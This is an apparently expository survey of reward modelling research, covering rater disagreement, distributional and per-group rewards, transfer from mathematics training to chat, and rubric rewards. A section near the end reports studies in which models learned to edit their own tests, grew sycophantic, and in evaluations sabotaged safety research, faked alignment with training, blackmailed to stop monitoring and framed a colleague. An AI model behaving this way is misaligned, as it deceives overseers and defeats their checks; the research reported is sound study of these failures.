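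Collecting repeated labels from the same person allows weaker assumptions about the population. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) lets each user have their own utilities, between 0 and 1, for every task. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known β. With β = 5, suppose 70% of people value A at 0.2 more than B, so they choose A 73.1% of the time. The other 30% value B at 0.8 more than A, so they choose A only 1.8% of the time. If each person labels the pair once, A is expected to get 51.7% of the labels, although B's average utility is 0.10 higher.

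With *d* comparisons from each person, of which A wins *W*, the natural estimate of that person's score difference is ln(*W*/(*d* − *W*)). It is infinite whenever one answer wins every time. One of the methods that Aiyer and Shao propose replaces it with

$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}$$

and averages the result over people, with *H*<sub>0</sub> = 0. In the example, this method puts A ahead with anything from one to four comparisons per person, however many people take part. From five onwards it correctly puts B ahead.

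Aiyer and Shao prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of repeats that grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two answers' averages. A method that varies the number of repeats at random needs only a constant number on average. A simpler method, which forces each person's estimate into the allowed range before averaging, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ². Few existing data sets come close even to the smaller requirement. The January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, and those votes may not have been repeats of the same comparison.

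The method also assumes that everyone has the same β, so it treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences. It would give too much weight to a decisive person with mild preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) makes a similar assumption but uses each rater's response time instead of repeats. It relies on a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce quick choices. With long written answers, reading speed would also affect response time.

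### Majority votes, weighted votes and soft labels

When several people have judged the same pair, a developer can combine their votes before training. Let *c* be the label for answer A, and *d* the gap between the two answers' scores. The Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L = -c \ln \sigma(d) - (1-c)\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Majority voting sets *c* to 1 if most raters chose A and to 0 otherwise. This works well when raters apply the same standard and make independent mistakes. If three such raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But a 51–49 split gets the same label as a unanimous vote.

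In the earlier example, majority labels from the whole population would put A first instead of B. But with only three raters per pair, the majority favours A over B in 51.5% of votes, and a model trained on many such pairs still puts B first. Changing the order would take more than 450 raters per pair. The number of raters per pair may look like a quality-control choice, but it can determine which answer is ranked first.

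Counting all votes equally also loses accuracy when some raters are much more reliable than others. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the best rater does better alone. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights the votes instead. It uses labels from several raters on every pair, with a record of who gave each one. It measures how closely each rater's labels vary with every other rater's, and computes the weights from the leading eigenvector of the resulting covariance matrix. The raters whose labels best match the others' get the largest weights, and they are likely to be the most accurate if raters' errors are independent.

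Chhan's team tested this on simulated walking and running tasks, with crowds of 7, 11 or 15 scripted raters who mostly had error rates between 15% and 40%. Weighted votes usually led to better policies than majority votes, especially when reliability varied widely within the crowd. The results are preliminary, and each average leaves out the best two and worst two of ten runs.

The method assumes that most raters want the same thing. Someone who consistently wants the opposite looks like a rater who is nearly always wrong, so the formula can give that person a negative weight and count their votes in reverse. Chhan and colleagues point out that the weights can also reveal such a minority, which would let a developer treat it as a separate group. That requires rater identifiers, which public preference data sets often omit.

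Soft labels preserve the disagreement by setting *c* to the share of raters who chose A. For a 2–1 vote, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln 2, or 0.69, while a majority label keeps pushing them apart. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two on data with several votes per pair. They trained models on the PersonalLLM dataset and tested them on PPE-P, a benchmark of preferences between chatbot replies. Accuracy was almost the same, at 59.2% with soft labels and 59.5% with majority labels. But the average cross-entropy, which penalizes misplaced confidence, was 0.73 with soft labels and 1.25 with majority labels. Soft labels prevented most of the overconfidence, though a model that always predicted 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.69.

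Soft labels, which record the share of raters who prefer each answer, don't change how the raters' preferences are combined. Training on these shares gives the same loss as training on each vote separately if every pair counts equally, so the scores still follow the Borda count. If two answers get the same score, it can mean either that everybody finds them equally good or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

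### Rewards with a mean and a variance

A reward model can represent that difference if it outputs a range of values for each answer. In the mean-and-variance version that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, an answer's value across raters follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The predicted preference is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

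where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the loss is −ln *P* for the labelled winner. A second version assigns probabilities to ten fixed values and makes no assumption about the shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of such distributional rewards.

The developer can then penalise answers that divide people. If answer A has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, A is better on average. But A's first percentile is −3.5 and B's is −0.2, so a cautious policy would choose B.

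Siththaranjan's team tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The standard was usually clear from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other standard. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe reply and one harmful one.

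| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply (%) | Matched people's choices on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, first percentile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
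| Ten values, first percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Ranking replies by the first percentile of the ten-value distribution roughly halved the share of harmful choices compared with ranking by a single score. Without this cautious ranking, both distributional models did worse than the single score. The experiment tested only the ranking of fixed replies, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the conflict in the data. Cautious ranking would also penalize a joke that half of users love, because the model can't distinguish dangerous disagreement from harmless disagreement.

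The spread is also hard to interpret, because comparisons alone do not determine it. For 70% of raters to prefer A, the fraction inside Φ has to be 0.52. A difference in means of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives this, and so does a difference of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Since raters compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt could have its own multiplier. So if the spread is larger on one prompt than on another, the difference may not reflect anything about the raters.

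Their remedy is to add labels that place single answers on a fixed scale. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ<sub>1</sub> and a high threshold τ<sub>2</sub>. If *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the normal scores that correspond to the two probabilities of a yes, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

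With thresholds of −1 and 1, an answer that passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has *z*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *z*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If it passes the low threshold 97.7% of the time instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1. The training loss is the soft-label loss for the comparisons plus a weighted loss for predicting whether each answer falls below, between or above the thresholds.

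Fang's team trained on four data sets with split votes from people or language-model judges. The table gives accuracy for two of them when training started from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. RewardBench is a second benchmark of paired answers.

| Reward model | MultiPref, RewardBench (%) | MultiPref, PPE-P (%) | HelpSteer3, RewardBench (%) | HelpSteer3, PPE-P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, soft labels | 71.7 | 59.3 | 79.4 | 60.9 |
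| Single score, majority labels | 75.9 | 57.1 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| Mean and variance | 73.2 | 57.7 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
| Mean and variance with anchors | 80.4 | 58.2 | 83.8 | 61.4 |

Adding a variance without anchors brought no consistent benefit, which fits the identification argument. With anchors, the RewardBench score was more than 4 points above the best other result, but on PPE-P the difference was about a point in either direction. The anchors came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model than the one being trained, and may have helped by showing the reward model what a good answer looks like. None of the comparison models received the same extra labels, so the experiment can't separate that effect from the benefit of a well-defined variance. Information about how people differ still has to come from the votes, because a single judge's thresholds contain none.

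The reward models differed more when Fang and colleagues used them to train policies, with another reward model's scores as the true reward. Policies trained with majority labels, or with a variance but no anchors, soon got worse, while those trained with anchors kept their gains. Because the true reward is a single score, the test measures protection against over-optimisation and doesn't show whether the policies served people with different tastes.

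### Separate rewards for raters and groups

If the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can fit a separate reward for each rater or group. Each reward uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, computed only on labels from that rater or group. In the three-answer example, this recovers the two groups' rankings, A, B, C and B, C, A, instead of a compromise that neither group holds.

Such models need many labels from each person. Chhan and colleagues note that one method for learning individual rewards used 7,500 pairs per user. A hierarchical model needs fewer because it starts each rater's estimate at the population average and shifts it toward the rater's own choices as their labels accumulate. Suppose the population picks the longer reply 70% of the time, and the model counts that average as ten of the rater's own choices. A rater who picks the longer reply five times out of five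 then gets an estimate of 80% ((5 + 7)/15). *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a model of this type for clinicians' judgements on ambiguous tasks in mental healthcare, to avoid overfitting single questions while keeping differences between annotators.

Modelling groups of raters instead of individuals takes less data, but the groups have to be defined. Grouping people by age or nationality can put together people who want different replies, and methods that infer groups from the labels often need the developer to set the number of groups in advance. At deployment, a personalised policy also needs a way to assign each new user to a group.

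A developer who wants one policy for everybody still has to combine the groups' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), aims to do as well as possible for whoever is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r_g(y)\,]$$

Here π is the policy and *r<sub>g</sub>* is the reward of group *g*. Suppose one group ranks the answers A, B, C and the other ranks them B, C, A, and each group scores its first choice 2, its second 1 and its third 0. Always giving B leaves the worse-off group with 1. Giving A a third of the time and B the rest of the time gives both groups an average of 1.33, so the best policy under this rule is a mixture.

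That calculation doesn't use the group sizes of 51% and 49%, so a group of 1% would have the same influence. This protects small minorities, but it also lets a few people with unusual demands hold everyone else back.

Comparisons identify only differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues note. Adding 5 to all of the first group's scores would leave its comparisons unchanged, but the second group would then have the lower score under every policy, and the rule would always give B. The objective therefore needs a common scale, such as each group's gain over the untrained policy, and the comparisons do not supply one.

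### When several answers are acceptable

Forced choices can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three replies to a prompt, instead of picking the best. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Three language models wrote the replies, and three participants judged the replies to each prompt and gave reasons. After filtering, the study had 107 prompts and 963 ratings, of which 625 (65%) were acceptances.

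In 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues argue that using only the most accepted reply as the training target treats a legitimate view as an error.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If every participant had accepted 65% of replies at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The first reply, A, came top in 57 prompts, B in 36 and C in 14, although B had slightly more acceptances in total than A. Random ratings, with ties going to the earlier letter, would give similar expected numbers of 56, 31 and 19. These counts alone don't show whether the ratings reflect coexisting cultural perspectives or generous or careless rating. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some of the discarded replies had coherent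 local or practical justifications.

Chua's team did not train a reward model, and training with one does not necessarily eliminate the second-ranked reply. In standard RLHF, with a KL penalty of strength β, a score gap of *g* multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the lower-scoring one by e<sup>*g*/β</sup>. Equal scores leave the odds unchanged. A gap of 0.1 multiplies them by 2.7 when β is 0.1, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. A second-ranked reply that most people accept can therefore survive mild optimisation but almost disappear under strong optimisation, even with the same labels and reward model.

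In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values*, which Chua and colleagues cite, Ali and colleagues (2026) show that the raters' demographics, the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training method can all change how a model behaves.

### Choosing how to combine judgements

Researchers who treat disagreement as error have good reasons. Raters make mistakes, a majority vote corrects many of them with little effort, and some questions that divide people have right answers. If three raters disagree about whether a reply contains a false date, treating the split as a legitimate difference of opinion would train the policy to be wrong some of the time. Chhan's assumption that most raters share one goal is reasonable when the task is teaching a robot to walk.

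When raters want different things from a reply, the same procedure removes information that a developer could have used. Zhang's data set needs both treatments because its raters disagreed about length and about mistakes in the replies. A developer could check factual claims separately and keep the disagreement about style, as long as raters judge the two separately.

Even if we knew everyone's true preferences, we would still have to choose a rule for combining them. In the 51–49 example, majority rule picks A, which nearly half the population ranks last, and the Borda count picks B, which a majority likes less than A. Choosing between these rules is a value judgement about whether it is worse to overrule a small majority or to give 49% of people their last choice. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled labels amounts to choosing the Borda count, often without anyone having considered the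 alternatives.

Developers can change the rule for combining raters' preferences without collecting new labels if they first train a model to predict what share of people would prefer each answer in any pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that these shares are enough to compute the Borda count, pairwise majorities, and Copeland's rule, which counts how many majority votes each answer wins and loses.

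Pairwise vote totals are not enough for a rule based on first choices. If one person ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts A first. If the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, the pairs still split evenly, but one person puts A first. A developer who wants to count first choices has to ask for them when collecting the data.

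## Whether skills trained on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones

Researchers can't easily tell from published models whether training on mathematics also makes a model better at giving advice. RLVR and RLHF models differ in both prompts and reward, and they also tend to differ in starting point, optimiser and amount of data.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions. Each run used 5,000 prompts from one of three pools: competition mathematics, questions with reference answers from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and open-ended chat. In some runs a verifier compared the final answer with the reference, while in others an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the whole response without seeing the reference. Every run made 15 passes over its prompts using proximal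 policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group's mean.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
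| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

HumanEval is a set of programming problems. The last two columns give the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the policy's answer to an older GPT-4 model's. AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for answer length.

The five trained policies perform similarly on mathematics and code. The one trained on chat solved three fewer MATH-500 problems than the one trained on mathematics with a verifier, although only 4.4% of the chat policy's prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The policies differ widely on conversation, and neither the prompts nor the reward alone explains the difference. Compared with training on mathematics with a verifier, changing only the reward adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and changing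 only the prompts to cover many subjects adds 5.2. Changing both adds 17.9 points, nearly twice the sum of the two separate gains.

The likely reason is that using a reward model and training on broader questions help only when combined. Answers to a competition problem differ mainly in correctness, so there is little else for a reward model to score. Answers to a broader question also differ in clarity and usefulness, which a verifier doesn't measure.

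Chat prompts have no reference answers for a verifier to use, so the design can't show what would happen if a checkable reward covered the qualities that matter in conversation. Rubric rewards are an attempt at such a reward.

Only language models rated the conversations. The original judge was Qwen2-72B. When Yin's team had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge the same answers, the chat policy's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics policy's from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat policy still led, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge. Its answers were longer, but length explains little of the lead, which was still 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. It is harder to rule out that the reward model and both judges share preferences that people don't have.

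### How much of the gain is new skill

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, but some of that gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers rather than from mathematical skill carrying over to conversation. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses ran into the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training. Almost any training that rewards complete answers would fix this.

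Yin's team also started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training it on chat with a reward model raised the score to 35.1. So most of the apparent transfer from mathematics to conversation seems to depend on starting from a model that hasn't learned to converse.

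Chat training may also help with mathematics by drawing out skill that the model already had. The four policies tested after the first of 15 passes had already made between half and three quarters of their final gain on MATH-500. One pass is only four batches of about a thousand answers, which is probably too few to teach much new skill. Yin and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% while formatting errors were rare throughout. But they count repetitive or broken output as a reasoning error, so the drop doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that training drew out existing skill.

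Giving the base model repeated attempts at each problem is another way to look for skill it already had. On three years of AIME competition problems, the base model solved 7.7% with one attempt, and the policy trained on mathematics solved 14.3%. With 32 attempts each, the figures were 33.3% and 38.9%. On the 2026 exam alone, with 32 attempts each, the base model did better than both the mathematics and chat policies, though it led the mathematics policy by only two problems out of 30. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, review other work in which the advantage of RLVR shrinks when the base model gets as many attempts. They also cite studies in which longer training or different rewards led to solutions that sampling the base model didn't find, so RLVR can probably do more than draw out existing skill.

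### Training on both kinds of task

A developer who wants a model to be good at both mathematics and chat can train it on a mix of the two kinds of prompt. When Yin's team used an equal mix and the reward model scored all the responses, the policy reached 78.6 on MATH-500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. Using the verifier for the mathematics half changed the scores to 81.0 and 46.5. The improvement in mathematics may be chance, since a repeat of the first run with another random seed reached 80.6. The 7.5-point drop on AlpacaEval is larger than the 1.5-point difference between the two seeds on that benchmark.

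Training in two stages costs twice as much and gives a less tidy result.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Many subjects, verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

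Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of training determines which gain the policy keeps. The AlpacaEval scores don't fit this conclusion well, because the policies that trained on chat first did better than those that trained on it last. All four did worse on AlpacaEval than the policy trained on chat alone, but about as well on Arena-Hard. With one run per setup, the safest conclusion is that a policy can keep most of both gains in either order.

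Conversation scores kept rising as the number of chat prompts grew. AlpacaEval rose from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000, while MATH-500 rose only from 76.4 to 79.2. The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the gains may come from the extra prompts, the extra training, or both.

### Why other studies seem to disagree

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, seem to find much more transfer from mathematics. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, one with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions.

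| Training | Mathematics | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, with long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, without long reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Their audit of more than 20 published models found the same pattern, with reinforcement learning preserving other abilities better than supervised training. They measure this with a transferability index:

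$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

For the policy trained by reinforcement learning, the relative gains average 52% on the non-reasoning tasks and 176% on mathematics, so the index is 29. The index would be about 5 without CoQA, a test that asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. A score of 10 is so low for a model of this size that the base model was probably answering in the wrong format.

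The "non-reasoning" tasks, such as checking whether a text contains an invented fact, also have right answers, so transfer to them doesn't show that a model writes better advice. Huan's and Yin's results are therefore compatible. Reinforcement learning on mathematics does little damage to other abilities and helps a base model answer properly, but it doesn't teach the qualities that judges of open-ended answers look for.

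Supervised training also hurt the base model in Yin's experiments. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered its MATH-500 score to 65.8, and fine-tuning it on 5,000 conversations lowered the score to 46.2. One likely reason is that supervised training makes a model imitate text it would seldom write, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of its own answers. Huan's team measured a much smaller KL divergence from the base model after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

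When reinforcement learning follows supervised training, it also matters when the supervised training stops. According to *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), reasoning on unfamiliar tasks first improves during supervised training and then declines, and reinforcement learning mainly restores what was lost. A model given too much supervised training will therefore seem to gain more general skill from reinforcement learning than one stopped earlier.

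Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, conclude more pessimistically that reasoning learned from mathematics doesn't generalise to chat. Their conclusion rests partly on four published models trained for mathematics, which scored well below their own chat-trained models. But at least two of the four learned by copying a larger model's solutions, so their low scores may come from supervised training. Another, SimpleRL-Zoo, used reinforcement learning on the base model Qwen2.5-7B, and its results look much like Yin's. On AlpacaEval 2, the base model scored 4.5, compared with 35.4 for SimpleRL-Zoo and 48.4 for the same base model after Bhaskar's team trained it on chat with a reward model.

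Bhaskar and colleagues applied the training method itself to open-ended requests. Their policies wrote out long reasoning before answering, as RLVR models do for mathematics, and a reward model scored only the final answer. Averaged over three chat benchmarks, these policies scored 3.3 to 8.2 points higher than policies trained in the same way without the reasoning. People comparing answers also preferred one of the reasoning models to its counterpart. In other runs, training on an equal mix of chat and mathematics prompts improved both skills.

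The choice of reward model mattered more than the reasoning. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with reasoning averaged 14.8 on chat with a weak reward model and 39.0 with a strong one. But with the strong one, the policy's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 61.1 to 47.7, a drop that doesn't appear in Yin's results.

### Answering when unsure

A test that counts only correct answers can hide how a policy handles questions it can't reliably answer. If a policy has a 5% chance of guessing right, a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else gives a guess an average reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" a reward of 0, so training favours the guess.

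Tu and colleagues compared two models of the same size and family on factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the other model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%, so the second model was mostly more willing to answer. This willingness could do more damage in conversation than in mathematics, because nobody checks most of the answers and people notice fewer errors in assertive ones.

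The exact reward may not be the cause, however, because a model of the same size that learned reasoning by supervised training left only 76 questions unanswered. Worse judgement is not inevitable either. DeepSeek-R1 left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but it was more accurate on the questions both models answered, and its stated confidence was closer to its real accuracy.

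### Whether reward hacking carries over

Policies can also learn to earn a reward without doing the task, as they did with the word "python". This is called reward hacking, and a policy that learns it on one task may try it on another.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and can edit the file that tests it. The training reward depends on this test, while a separate calculation gives the true reward. Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 190 of them by cheating. After further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did. The cheating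 carried over to other programming tests, where models wrote in the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of transfer between code and conversation. Training a policy to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detection transferred less well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred between code and either sycophancy or excessive length, compared with 0.75 to 0.77 between those two conversational faults. A detector that works well on code could therefore miss the sycophancy that develops alongside the cheating.

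A more worrying possibility is that reward hacking leads to other kinds of harmful behaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about some hacks, in its prompt or in additional training documents, and then trained it on programming tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, and in unrelated tests it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and faked agreement with its training. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training on examples of hacking harmless tasks, and some of the resulting models also became misaligned.

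Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, hinted at two ways to cheat, and trained the model until it cheated almost every time. They combined ten measures of misalignment, such as whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat scored higher than models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed, so programming practice alone doesn't explain the change.

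When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the policies still learned to hack but ended up about as well behaved as policies that had never learned to. The reward and the behaviour were the same, so what carried over must have depended partly on what hacking implied in context. Training the model beforehand on 56,000 documents with the same message did not prevent misalignment. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's descriptions of hacking are therefore a poor guide to how training on hacks will affect it.

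Other attempts found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained four openly available models on programming problems with three loopholes (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). The models usually learned to hack, but their misalignment was uneven. One of the worst, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, averaged 12.8% misalignment across six tests. In one test, it framed a colleague for breaking financial rules in 65% of trials, which accounts for about five sixths of that average, but it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. A version trained without loopholes also became more misaligned, so hacking can't explain all of the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o showed no misalignment on the main measure after fine-tuning on examples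 of reward hacking, although internal activity linked to a "toxic persona" increased.

The choice of tests accounts for some of this disagreement. Jose and Stastny's measure gives a fifth of its weight to two scenarios in which earlier studies had found an effect, and they kept only the general measures that distinguished between their models. These choices make the measure sensitive, but it is a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The models and their earlier training also differ, and describing hacks in a prompt or in documents may itself affect what a model learns from using them.

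These studies mostly involve programming tests with loopholes. Far less is known about policies that learn to exploit people's weaknesses, for example by flattering them. The rise in code gaming after sycophancy training suggests that this behaviour also carries over, but it is a single result.

### Why models do worse on work that is hard to check

Models that excel at mathematics can be much less impressive on open-ended work, and the training reward is one possible reason. Yin's runs on questions from many subjects support this explanation. The runs differed only in the reward, and replacing the verifier with a reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval while changing every mathematics score by less than 2 points. But the models were small and trained for about three hours, and developers of the strongest models already combine both kinds of reward.

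Open-ended work may also demand more general ability. On the chat benchmarks, general ability seems to matter less than the reward used in training. In Yin's experiments, moving from a 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.7 points after training on mathematics with a verifier, and by 2.4 points after training on chat with a reward model. The gap between the two kinds of training was about 30 points at either size. Bhaskar's best model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 54.1 on chat and creative writing, compared with 32.1 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, these benchmarks consist of fairly short requests. Planning a research project or judging an unfamiliar body of evidence could depend much more on general ability.

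Some of the unevenness may come from measurement. Solving 80% of a set of problems and winning 30% of comparisons against GPT-4 are different kinds of score, so the lower number doesn't show that a model is worse at conversation than at mathematics. Mathematics scores can also be too high. Tu's team found that several reported gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared when they gave models equal numbers of attempts and accounted for test problems that had leaked into the training data. On open-ended tasks, the chat policy's score fell by almost two thirds when a different judge scored the same answers.

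The three explanations differ on what should narrow the gap. If the reward is the main cause, retraining a large model with a better reward for open-ended work should narrow it. If general ability is the main cause, the gap should narrow as models improve, whichever reward they train on. If measurement is the cause, the gap should narrow when experts judge the work without knowing who or what produced it. Testing these predictions would require varying the reward on a large model and paying experts to assess long pieces of work, which is far more expensive than running a benchmark.

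## Making open-ended quality checkable with rubrics and references

Yin's team could not use a verifier on chat prompts because those prompts have no reference answers. Several groups have tried to approximate a verifier by breaking the question of how good an answer is into smaller yes-or-no questions. They usually use a rubric, a list of criteria against which a language model, called the judge, checks each answer.

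### A medical question and its rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). Correcting the acidity that fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq.

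A language model turned the reference answer into seven criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In training, these labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no. The table applies this to two invented answers. Answer A works through the formula, notes that such severe acidosis needs care, and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B consists only of advice to give about 150 mEq as a partial correction, because correcting too fast is dangerous.

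| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs care | 0.3 | Yes | No |
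| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Answer A recommends five times the reference dose and still scores 0.38 because it meets other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums, where meeting easy criteria makes up for missing a critical one. One remedy is to group criteria into a single item that counts only if the answer meets all of them. But the developer has to choose the groups carefully. If the formula were grouped with the safe dose, both answers would lose the same 1.0, because B contains no formula.

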